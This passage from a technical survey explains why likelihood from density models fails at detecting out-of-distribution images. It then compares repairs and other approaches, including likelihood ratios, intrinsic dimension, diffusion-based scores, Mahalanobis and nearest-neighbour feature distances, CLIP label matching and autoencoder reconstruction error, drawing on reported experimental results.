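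In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, images of a single colour had the highest density. The model trained on CIFAR-10 encoded them at only 0.589 bits per dimension. Moving the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers towards grey also raised their density.

Their mathematical analysis has a similar conclusion. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic function around a point and assumed that the two collections have the same average pixel values, which is roughly true. For the constant-volume Glow, the average advantage of house numbers in log-density is then approximately

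(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the bell curve, and the three α values depend on the network's weights for the three colour channels. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds that of the house numbers in each channel. Every term is a square multiplied by a positive number, so the advantage can't be negative whatever weights the network learns. House numbers have the same centre as CIFAR-10 images and vary less around it. The approximation is crude, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge, but it correctly predicts the direction of the failure and how the datasets rank by its severity.

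These accounts explain why smooth images receive high densities, but not why a model that gives images of house numbers such high densities never generates one.

Kamkari and colleagues answer that the high-density region has too little volume to hold much probability. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts 99% of its probability on a thin sheet measuring 1 × 1 × 0.001 units and 1% on a thin thread measuring 1 × 0.001 × 0.001 units. The thread has one-thousandth of the sheet's volume, so its density is about ten times higher, even though 99 of every 100 samples come from the sheet.

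The number of long directions is called the local intrinsic dimension. Images have far more long directions than the example, and each one that a novel image lacks further multiplies the density it can have. This also explains why a model trained on simple images doesn't make the same mistake with more complex ones. It would have to give a complex collection substantial probability to give it high density, and it would then generate such images.

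To use this idea in a detector, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension around an input by using the flow's derivatives to count the directions in which its reverse transformation, from *z* back to the image, stretches space by more than a small threshold. The detector treats an input as familiar only if its density and intrinsic dimension are both high. With this rule, the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 rose from 0.063 to 0.936, and the AUROC for the reverse pairing stayed at 0.987.

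The AUROC figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of values for the rule's two thresholds at each false-alarm rate. A designer couldn't identify that pair without novel examples. Kamkari and colleagues also note that, on images, their estimator for diffusion models gives very different dimensions from established estimators. They think the method works anyway because it needs only the ranking of the dimensions.

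### Whether the model is wrong

Zhang and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the models are inaccurate. If the source of CIFAR-10 never produces images of house numbers, their true density is zero, and a model that gives them a high density has made an error.

Such an error can be tiny. Suppose 1,000,000 familiar images each have a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and 10,000 novel images have a probability of zero. If a model moves 1% of the total probability from the familiar images to the novel ones and spreads it evenly, each novel image has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and each familiar image has 0.99 in 1,000,000. Every novel image is then more probable than any familiar one, yet 99% of what the model generates is familiar. The average log-probability of a familiar image falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83, so the error would barely change the result of the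 usual test on held-out familiar data. With 100 novel images, the same reversal requires moving only 0.01% of the probability.

A poor choice of model can cause larger errors. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting bell curve has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. The curve's density is highest at 0, even though 0 is a very unusual value in the data. This would happen if the data formed two tight clusters near −1 and 1.

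Experiments also support the view that the models are at fault. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to lower its density on a chosen set of novel images, which removed the failure for that set. Zhang and colleagues did the same with a version of PixelCNN and found that the density of familiar images could stay high. So these networks can represent a solution that avoids the failure, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of architecture and maximum-likelihood training, which penalises a model heavily for giving too little density to real data and only lightly for giving too much elsewhere.

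Kamkari and colleagues agree that familiar and novel images probably don't overlap, but they dispute that poor fit causes novel images' high densities. Their flows gave novel images higher densities than images the flows had generated. A flow is by definition a perfect model of its own output, so fitting error can't explain this result. Density can therefore fail as a sign of novelty even when the model fits its source exactly. The result doesn't show that the true distribution of photographs would also give novel images higher densities, so both explanations can be partly correct.

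### Why the density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that low density would be an unreliable sign of novelty even if a designer knew the exact density of the training distribution. Density depends on how the data are recorded. For example, it changes when lengths are recorded as logarithms instead of in metres.

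They argue that, with unlimited data, a method should give the same result for a scene in every image format, because an image file is one of many possible records of the scene and a reversible change of format loses no information. Density does not meet this requirement, because a change of coordinates raises density where it squeezes points together and lowers it where it spreads them apart.

A one-dimensional example shows how far this can go. Let *x* lie between 0 and 1 with density *p*(*x*) = 2*x*, so that values near 0 are rare and values near 1 are common. The density is 0.2 at *x* = 0.1 and 1.8 at *x* = 0.9. Now record each value as *z* = *x*². The slope of this function is 2*x*, and the change-of-variables formula divides the old density by the slope:

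*p*(*z*) = 2*x* / 2*x* = 1

Every point now has the same density, so a threshold can't separate them. The data haven't changed, since the chance that *x* is below 0.1 and the chance that *z* is below 0.01 are both 1%. Recording *w* = *x*⁴ instead reverses the original ranking, because the density becomes 1/(2*x*²), which is 50 at *x* = 0.1 and about 0.6 at *x* = 0.9.

The function *x*² works because it is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value below *x*. Le Lan and Dinh extend the method to many dimensions by applying it to each coordinate in turn, conditional on the earlier coordinates. Testing whether a point lies in the typical set does not solve the problem, because every point in the new coordinates has exactly the average log-density and so passes the test.

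Zhang and colleagues reply correctly that inputs outside the support of the training distribution stay outside it in any coordinates. But Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is above zero everywhere, which fits the models designers use. When Zhang and colleagues gave celebrity faces to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, every face received a density above zero. A detector based on such a model has to compare positive densities, which depend on the coordinates.

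### Why a low density isn't a high probability of novelty

Density alone also leaves out half of the calculation. Let *q*(*x*) be the density of novel inputs and π the share of inputs that are novel. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is novel is

*P*(novel | *x*) = π*q*(*x*) / (π*q*(*x*) + (1 − π)*p*(*x*))

The chance that an input *x* is novel depends on the ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), where *q* is the density of novel inputs and *p* is the density of familiar ones, so *p*(*x*) alone doesn't determine it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, one centred on 0 for familiar inputs and one centred on 2 for novel inputs. The familiar density is 0.054 at both −2 and 2, so a density score is the same for both. But the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. If half of all inputs are novel, an input at 2 has an 88% chance of being novel and an input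 at −2 has a 0.25% chance.

In this case, a detector that uses the exact familiar density has an AUROC of 0.855, while one that ranks inputs by the ratio reaches the maximum of 0.921. Li and colleagues point out that a designer could approach that maximum with a badly wrong density model by centring its bell curve far to the left of 0. The model's density would then fall steadily from left to right across the data, ranking the inputs in the same order as the ratio.

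A better density model can therefore be a worse detector, as experiments on images confirm. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true source of the data and partly trained a second model on 40,000 images from the first. The second model fitted the data worse (3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45) but detected celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first model's exact density. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on faces and found that a better fit didn't consistently improve detection of CIFAR-10 images.

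In terms of the formula, a low-density rule assumes that novel inputs are equally likely everywhere. In that case *q*(*x*) is constant, and ranking by low *p*(*x*) is the same as ranking by the ratio. But whether inputs are equally likely everywhere depends on the coordinates, just as density does. For example, inputs spread evenly over *x* are not spread evenly over *x*². The ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates, because changing them multiplies *p* and *q* by the same factor, which cancels.

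### Ratios, complexity and typicality as repairs

Several repairs supply the missing *q*(*x*) with a second model. The score is then a likelihood ratio:

score = log *q*(*x*) − log *p*(*x*)

In 2019, Ren and colleagues trained *q* on randomly altered familiar inputs. In 2020, Schirrmeister and colleagues instead used a broad collection of images. If *q* and the main model both give smooth images a high density for the same reasons, subtracting one from the other removes that shared advantage.

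Serrà and colleagues used an ordinary image compressor instead of a second network. Their score is −log₂ *p*(*x*) − *L*(*x*), where *L*(*x*) is the length of the compressed file in bits. Glow encodes an average house number in about 7,300 bits and an average CIFAR-10 image in about 10,600. Suppose the compressor uses 10,000 bits for the house number and 17,000 for the CIFAR-10 image. The scores are then −2,700 and −6,400, so the house number has the higher novelty score. This is because training on CIFAR-10 shortened Glow's encoding of the CIFAR-10 image much more than its encoding of the house number.

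Kamkari and colleagues compared these repairs using the same trained flows. The table gives the AUROC, with the familiar data first in each pairing.

| Score | Clothing / digits | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / faces | House numbers / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Likelihood ratio (Ren) | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Complexity correction | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
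| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |

The complexity correction fixes the two well-known failures, but both it and the likelihood ratio do worse than plain likelihood when the familiar images are simpler than the novel ones. Kamkari and colleagues note that researchers often leave out these easy pairings, which hides the drop in performance. Zhang and colleagues explain why the drop occurs. A likelihood ratio is the best possible score when *q* matches the novel inputs, and a *q* that suits one kind of novel input may suit another badly.

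Typicality tests flag both unusually low and unusually high densities. Zhang and colleagues accept that this catches house numbers but think it does so by compensating for the model's error. The test works regardless of why a novel input's density is unusual, but it misses novel inputs with ordinary densities. In a comparison published in 2025, a typicality test had an AUROC of 0.714 when distinguishing house numbers from the familiar CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.558 for CIFAR-100, whose images are much closer to those in CIFAR-10. The 2019 typicality paper reports that results for the same pair of datasets vary drastically from one density model to another.

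### Detectors based on diffusion models

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many current image generators. Training adds random noise of various strengths to images and teaches the network to estimate the original. If *x*ₜ is an image with noise of standard deviation σₜ, the best possible estimate *D*(*x*ₜ) satisfies

*D*(*x*ₜ) = *x*ₜ + σₜ² ∇log *p*(*x*ₜ)

The last term contains the gradient of the log-density, called the score function, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. A detector can therefore use a diffusion model to compute a likelihood, measure the size of the score function, or estimate how uncertain the denoised image is. It can also use the model's error in reconstructing an image, which is a form of prediction error.

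A better generator doesn't make likelihood a reliable sign of unfamiliar input. Using a diffusion model's likelihood, Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 for detecting house numbers against CIFAR-10, almost the same as with a flow. Their intrinsic-dimension rule raised the AUROC to 0.944. Li and colleagues found that the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a more modern design, also failed to identify novel images.

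*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the uncertainty of the denoised image. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and their spread is the posterior covariance. It equals σₜ² times the derivative of *D*, so it is large when a small change in the noisy image causes a large change in the estimate. EigenScore nudges the noisy image in opposite directions and compares the two estimates to find the few directions in which they differ most. At several noise levels, it scales the variances in these directions by their usual values on training images, then adds them up.

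Across 12 pairings of datasets, EigenScore had an average AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.584 for diffusion likelihood and 0.817 for the best reconstruction method. It scored 0.884 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where most methods do little better than guessing, but only 0.652 with the roles reversed.

These results depend on settings that the researchers tuned on validation data. With fixed settings, the average fell to 0.834, and the AUROC for faces against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.700 to 0.448. The supporting theory also doesn't establish that detection will work. It proves that a denoiser trained on familiar images makes larger errors on novel images than a denoiser trained on those novel images would. Detection requires those errors to be larger than the same denoiser's errors on familiar images, which doesn't follow, because some novel images may be easy for any denoiser.

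Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, measure the score function itself. Their detector, UFCOD, adds increasing amounts of noise to an image and computes the total squared size of a diffusion model's noise predictions and how much those predictions change from one noise level to the next. It then measures how far these two numbers are from those of about 100 familiar reference images. UFCOD uses the same model, trained on one dataset, for every task.

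Li, Qin and colleagues expect both numbers to be larger for novel images. Shoushtari and colleagues found the opposite for images of house numbers, which had smaller score functions than CIFAR-10 images. UFCOD can still flag such images because it looks for values above or below those of the reference images, much as a typicality test does.

The table compares the AUROCs from the two papers, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data in the first two columns of results.

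| Score | Source | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average of 12 pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | Shoushtari and colleagues | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | Shoushtari and colleagues | 0.825 | 0.884 | 0.869 |
| Diffusion likelihood | Li, Qin and colleagues | 0.046 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| UFCOD | Li, Qin and colleagues | 0.951 | 0.547 | 0.937 |

UFCOD has the higher average but is close to guessing on CIFAR-100, where EigenScore does well. The averages are not directly comparable, because the 12 pairings differ and UFCOD's include textures, which differ greatly from the familiar data. Li, Qin and colleagues also used competing models trained on CIFAR-10 for all 12 tasks, including those where faces or house numbers were the familiar data. That suits their aim of avoiding retraining but puts most of the older methods at a disadvantage. The two papers also report very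 different scores for diffusion likelihood on the same pair of datasets, 0.545 in one and 0.046 in the other, so small gains between papers are not good evidence of progress.

The bias towards simple inputs also occurs outside images. Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, trained a diffusion model on three-dimensional structures of proteins bound to small molecules, leaving out seven protein families. The model's likelihoods correctly ranked eight of nine test sets by how unfamiliar they were, and correlated with the errors of a separate network that predicts how strongly the molecules bind. But the scores of novel and familiar structures overlapped considerably, and the model scored one novel set with simple interactions as familiar. The researchers then added 18 measurements of the path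 each structure follows as the model transforms it into noise, such as how direct and how stable the path is. The combined detector identified the set that likelihood had missed.

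## Distance from known examples in a learned representation

Density models trained on pixels learn more about smoothness and local texture than about what an image shows. Distance-based detectors therefore compare a network's features instead of pixels, and flag an input whose features lie far from those of the training examples.

### Why features and not pixels

The distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing. Suppose an image has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with black pixels set to 0 and white pixels to 1. Moving the stripes sideways by one pixel reverses every value, so the shifted image is as far from the original as any image can be. A plain grey image, with every pixel set to 0.5, is only half as far away. A useful feature would barely change when the stripes move but change a lot when they disappear.

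Li and colleagues argue more generally that a detector should ignore differences that don't matter to its designer. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that learned the frequency of each breed would treat a typical dog as 100 times rarer than a typical cat, which doesn't help a designer who wants to detect other species. A coarser representation that ignores breed would work better. But the right representation depends on what the designer counts as novel, and Li and colleagues accept that it may be hard to specify. In practice, most designers use the features that a trained network computes just before its logits.

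### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score that works with any trained classifier. It takes four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features φ(*x*) of each one.
2. Average the features within each class *k* to get a class mean μₖ.
3. Subtract the class mean from each image's features, and use the differences to compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.
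4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

*M*(*x*) = minₖ (φ(*x*) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μₖ)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives a deviation more weight in directions where familiar features vary little. Without it, *M*(*x*) would be the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean.

The two distances can give different results. Suppose a class has two features, one that responds to fur and one that responds to whiskers. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.9. For an input with features (*a*, *b*), the formula becomes (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19.

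| Input | Features | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.2 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 20 |

Input A has more fur and more whiskers than average, which is fairly common in this class. Input B has more fur but fewer whiskers than average, a combination that familiar images almost never have. Euclidean distance ranks A as more novel, while Mahalanobis distance ranks B higher.

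If the features of each class follow a bell curve with covariance Σ, ranking inputs by the score *M*(*x*) is the same as ranking them by low density under the nearest class's curve. To justify the bell curves, Lee and colleagues show that a classifier built from them has the same form as softmax. This makes it plausible that a softmax classifier's features follow bell curves but doesn't prove it, because other distributions lead to the same form.

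With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as novel inputs, the Mahalanobis score reduced the FPR@95 from 67.5% for maximum softmax to 45.5%.

### The nearest-neighbour score

A detector can also compare an input directly with stored training examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide each training image's feature vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1, and store the results. They scale a new input's vector the same way. The input's score is the *k*-th smallest Euclidean distance from its vector to the stored ones. The distance between two such vectors is 0.17 when the angle between them is 10° and 1 when it is 60°.

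Using the *k*-th neighbour instead of the first prevents one stray training image from making a novel input look familiar. Sun and colleagues chose *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 200 for CIFAR-100.

This score doesn't assume that features follow bell curves, and Sun and colleagues found, using a statistical test on each class, that they did not. The assumption matters because if a class's features formed a ring, the class mean would lie in the empty middle, and an input there would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero despite being far from every training example.

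For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on five novel datasets, the average FPR@95 was 29.2% with nearest neighbours and 37.9% with the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but its average was worse because it did very badly on two collections of scenes (83.5% against 47.8% on one of them).

The two scores also need different amounts of memory and computation. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that comparing each input with stored examples can require a lot of computing resources when the dataset is large. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and a network with 1,024 features, the nearest-neighbour method stores about 1.3 billion numbers, whereas the class means and covariance matrix need about 2 million. However, Sun and colleagues point out that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images, and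 that inverting a covariance matrix can be numerically unstable.

### Correcting for feature length

Nearest neighbours lost their advantage in a larger comparison. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five novel datasets and found an average FPR@95 of 42.5% for the Mahalanobis score and 48.9% for nearest neighbours. However, the Mahalanobis score's performance varied widely between networks. On NINCO, a set of novel images checked to exclude ImageNet's classes, it accepted 31.3% of images with one network and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, the more accurate classifier.

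Müller and Hein trace the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If a class's features followed a bell curve in about 1,000 dimensions, their lengths would be nearly equal. In SwinV2-B, the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes, and images with longer feature vectors received higher novelty scores whether they were novel or not. Novel images with short feature vectors were therefore mistaken for familiar ones. These often include plain images of a single colour, which density models also mistake for familiar images.

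The correction is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. This lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the 44 classifiers. Two of the three that got worse already had feature lengths close to what bell curves would produce. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, the rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. In 17 separate tests of a CLIP-pretrained network on simple synthetic images, more than 10% of the images went undetected in 14 tests before the correction and in none after it.

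Discarding a feature vector's length entirely isn't always best. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divide each vector by its length raised to a power β, where β = 0 changes nothing and β = 1 removes the length. They choose β from the geometry of the familiar data, which usually works better than using a fixed value. They also warn that Mahalanobis detection isn't reliable in every case, because its performance can change substantially with a network's pretraining data and fine-tuning. Another variant, *MahaVar* (2026), adds a term for how much an input's distances to the class means vary.

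### When novel inputs share familiar features

None of these corrections helps if the network gives novel and familiar inputs the same features. In the experiment with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. Li and colleagues report that the network was 95% accurate on its three classes, but that the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

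To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell familiar images from novel ones using labelled features of each. They then computed its AUROC on images held back from training. A real detector has no labelled novel images to learn from, so they treat the oracle as a stand-in for the best possible feature-based detector. They call the difference between its AUROC and 1 "irreducible error".

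The test distinguishes a bad score from bad features. If the oracle also fails, designing a better distance probably won't help. But the oracle's error isn't a strict lower limit, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If novel inputs lay inside a ring of familiar ones, the oracle would fail but the nearest-neighbour score would succeed. The test also covers only the features it receives, and earlier layers may contain information that later ones have discarded.

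### How irrelevant directions hide useful ones

A novel input can get an ordinary distance score even when the network has features that identify it as novel. This can happen because the Mahalanobis score adds up deviations in every direction, and most directions may have nothing to do with the novelty.

Suppose the features of familiar inputs follow a standard bell curve in every direction, and novel inputs differ in only one, where their average is 4 standard deviations from the class mean. A detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.995. Adding 100 irrelevant directions reduces the AUROC to about 0.77, because each adds random variation to the total distance. Adding 1,000 reduces it to about 0.60.

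Li and colleagues looked for this effect in four ImageNet classifiers, using ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist (photographs of living things) as novel data. They pooled the familiar and novel features, found the directions in which the pooled features varied most, and computed the Mahalanobis score from only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions. The best of these choices raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

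The directions were selected using the novel images themselves, so the result shows how much irrelevant directions hurt detection, not how well a designer could do in practice. The selected directions also did not transfer between datasets. With one network, the top 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but made detection of textures and iNaturalist images significantly worse.

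Li and colleagues used the oracle and the selected directions to divide a detector's error into three parts. Suppose the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 0.80, and so an error of 0.20, while the best selection of directions raises the AUROC to 0.90 and the oracle reaches 0.94. Shared features then account for 0.06 of the error, irrelevant directions for 0.10, and other causes for the remaining 0.04. For the two vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, irrelevant directions explained almost all of the error that the oracle avoided.

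The covariance matrix can make the problem worse, because it gives the most weight to directions in which familiar features vary least, and novel inputs may not differ in those directions. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which turns the score into Euclidean distance, and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily. But Lee and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so the better choice depends on the network and the novel data.

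Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis score in 2021 to remove irrelevant directions using only familiar data. Their method fits a second bell curve to all the training features, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance under that curve from *M*(*x*). Deviations that count equally under both curves cancel, much as the advantage of smooth images can cancel in a likelihood ratio. Li and colleagues found that for ViTs the relative score gave little or no improvement over the ordinary score on ImageNet-OOD. In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 classifiers, the average FPR@95 was 41.8% for the relative score and 42.5% for the ordinary score.

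### How far scale and pretraining help

Broad pretraining gives a network more features, which should reduce the problem of shared features. Li and colleagues tested models of increasing size, up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error fell slowly as the models grew. Even with the largest model and labelled novel images to learn from, the oracle put more than 5% of random pairs of a novel and a familiar image in the wrong order.

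An error of that size is modest, but even the best of six practical detection scores did worse than the oracle at every model size. Selecting the right directions would have removed much of the difference, so larger networks still have useful features that the available distances don't use.

The pretraining data matter as well as the size. Across 54 models, the AUROC of maximum softmax on ImageNet-OOD rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, AUROC varied more among models with similar accuracy, depending on their pretraining data.

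Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, are more optimistic. They compared two detectors that don't need class labels, using features from pretrained image and language models that they didn't train further. One is a Mahalanobis score, which fits a single bell curve to all the familiar data. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and flags inputs where the ratio between the slope and curvature of the log-density is unusual. Across 59 pairings of model and task, both detectors improved with better features, and the gap between them became negligible for the strongest models. With weaker features from the language model BERT, each detector did better on one of two text datasets.

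ReSCOPED had an AUROC of 0.943 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, CIFAR-10 as the novel data, and features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. That is a strong result for near novelty and close to those of fine-tuned networks. However, DINOv3's pretraining collection is so large that it very probably contains CIFAR-10's everyday animals and vehicles. Although the detector's reference data lacked these classes, the result is therefore little evidence of how well ReSCOPED would detect objects that were also absent from pretraining.

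Researchers disagree about whether to fine-tune a pretrained network on the familiar classes first. According to Barkley and colleagues, Fort and colleagues argued in 2021 that fine-tuning large vision transformers was important for detecting novel inputs that resemble familiar ones. But *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four novel datasets. Fine-tuning may weaken features that don't help separate the known classes, which would explain the decline.

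A recent test is much harder, even for the largest networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set whose labels were wrong and whose true classes are not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the best combination was a DINOv3 network with the relative Mahalanobis score and length correction, which still accepted 64.4% of the images. No combination of model and detector tested, including those with vision-language models, had an FPR@95 below 51%.

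These images are an extreme selection, because human labellers had already mislabelled each one. The training images were labelled in a similar way and probably contain similar mistakes, so some of these kinds of object may have appeared in training. Even so, the result shows that scale hasn't solved the detection of novel objects that closely resemble known ones.

### Class names as reference points

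Vision-language models such as CLIP can measure an input image's distance from a class's name instead of from the class's training images. CLIP converts images and text into vectors in the same space, so that a photograph of a cat lies close to the phrase "a photo of a cat". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

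Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, describe the standard detector, maximum concept matching (MCM). It computes the similarity *s*ₖ between the image and each class name, divides by a temperature τ and applies softmax:

MCM(*x*) = maxₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ)

The detector flags images whose value is low. MCM, given ImageNet's class names but not trained on ImageNet images, had an average FPR@95 of 42.3% over four novel datasets.

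MCM has the same weakness as other softmax scores, because it depends only on differences between similarities. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.30 to "cat", 0.25 to "dog" and 0.20 to "truck". Its MCM value is 99.3%. A photograph of an airplane with similarities of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 to the same labels also has an MCM value of 99.3%, even though it is less similar to its best match.

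Adding names of things outside the known classes can fix this. Rozumnyi and colleagues describe NegLabel, which adds a list of "negative" words to the denominator and scores an image by the known classes' share of its total similarity. If the airplane has a similarity of 0.30 to the added word "aircraft", that share falls from 100% to less than 0.01%.

NegLabel takes its words from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the known class names. This should suit far novelty better than near novelty, since it leaves out the names of close relatives. A later method, EOE, uses a language model to suggest plausible outliers instead. Both methods resemble adding a "none of these" class, but they need only words, which are much easier to collect than images. They also change what counts as novel. CLIP has probably seen many airplanes, so an airplane is novel only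 because its class is missing from the designer's list. Miyai and colleagues count this change of definition among the main effects of vision-language models on the field.

### Using several layers

The last layer may have lost information that distinguishes novel inputs, so some detectors also measure distance in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues' original method used a weighted sum of Mahalanobis scores from several layers, which cut the FPR@95 from 45.5% to 8.6% when they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of house numbers. *TrustMix* (2026) uses a plain average of the distances from successive blocks of layers and also reports a better signal in deeper networks.

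Choosing the layers and their weights is difficult without novel examples. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) warns that weights fitted to one set of novel data may be specific to that set. Meza De la Jara and colleagues therefore choose layers using only unlabelled familiar images. They average the MCM scores across the layers in each possible combination and pick the combination whose averaged scores on those images are most concentrated. They assume that concentrated scores will be easier to separate from the scores of novel images.

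In experiments on seven kinds of image model, a single middle layer rarely beat the last one, and combining layers helped CLIP most and ordinary supervised ViTs hardly at all. CLIP's layers differ more from one another but tend to give the same top class, so each adds information that is consistent with the rest. For one CLIP model, combining layers lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. The rate fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on a collection of scenes. The best combination also changed with the familiar dataset, so a designer can't use one combination everywhere.

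## Prediction error as a measure of novelty

A trained network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training examples, so a detector can give a network a prediction task and treat a large error as a sign that the input is new. This method needs no class labels and, unlike the nearest-neighbour score, no stored examples, but the detector must be able to check the answer by itself. Suitable tasks include rebuilding the input, predicting the next observation and matching the output of another network.

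### Reconstructing the input

An autoencoder has two parts. An encoder *g* compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder *h* rebuilds the input from the code. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between an input's *n* values and the rebuilt ones:

*R*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)², where *x̂* = *h*(*g*(*x*))

The short code forces an autoencoder to rely on regularities in its training data. Suppose every training input is a pair of equal numbers between 0 and 1, such as (0.3, 0.3). The encoder can keep only the average, and the decoder can output it twice. Every training pair then comes back unchanged, while (0.2, 0.8) comes back as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.09.

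But (1000, 1000) also comes back unchanged, although it is far from every training input. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that every fully trained linear autoencoder has this weakness. Such an autoencoder projects inputs onto the flat surface that best fits the training data. That surface continues without limit, so an input can be any distance from the data and still have an error of zero. Networks built from ReLUs can fail in the same way because they become linear far from the training data, which is also why Hein and colleagues found classifiers overconfident there.

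Bouman and Heskes looked for such failures in an autoencoder that was trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and encoded each image as two numbers. They searched the possible codes for one that decoded to an image with a low error. The image they found shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, had an error of 0.022 on a blend of the two digits and at least 1.61 on normal digits.

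Bouman and Heskes searched for these images, so their experiment doesn't show how often a real source would produce one. The failure also depended on the choice of digits and on the network's random starting weights. In some cases a low-error region disappeared after one pass over the data and reappeared after the next. A designer who has only familiar data therefore can't tell whether an autoencoder will fail, though Bouman and Heskes recommend at least running a similar search.

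These results can't be explained by autoencoders learning to copy any input, as some have proposed, because a code of two numbers is far too small for that. Another proposed explanation is that familiar and novel images share low-level features. Similarly, flows give smooth images high densities whatever the images show. Some researchers also check whether an input's code is unusual, but Bouman and Heskes doubt that this always works, because unfamiliar images can have codes close to those of normal ones.

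Reconstruction error may also indicate novelty in normalizing flows, even though a flow can in theory reverse its steps and rebuild any input exactly. In practice, computers round numbers, and the rounding errors grow where the reverse transformation stretches space sharply. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* that this stretching occurs just outside the region that familiar images occupy.

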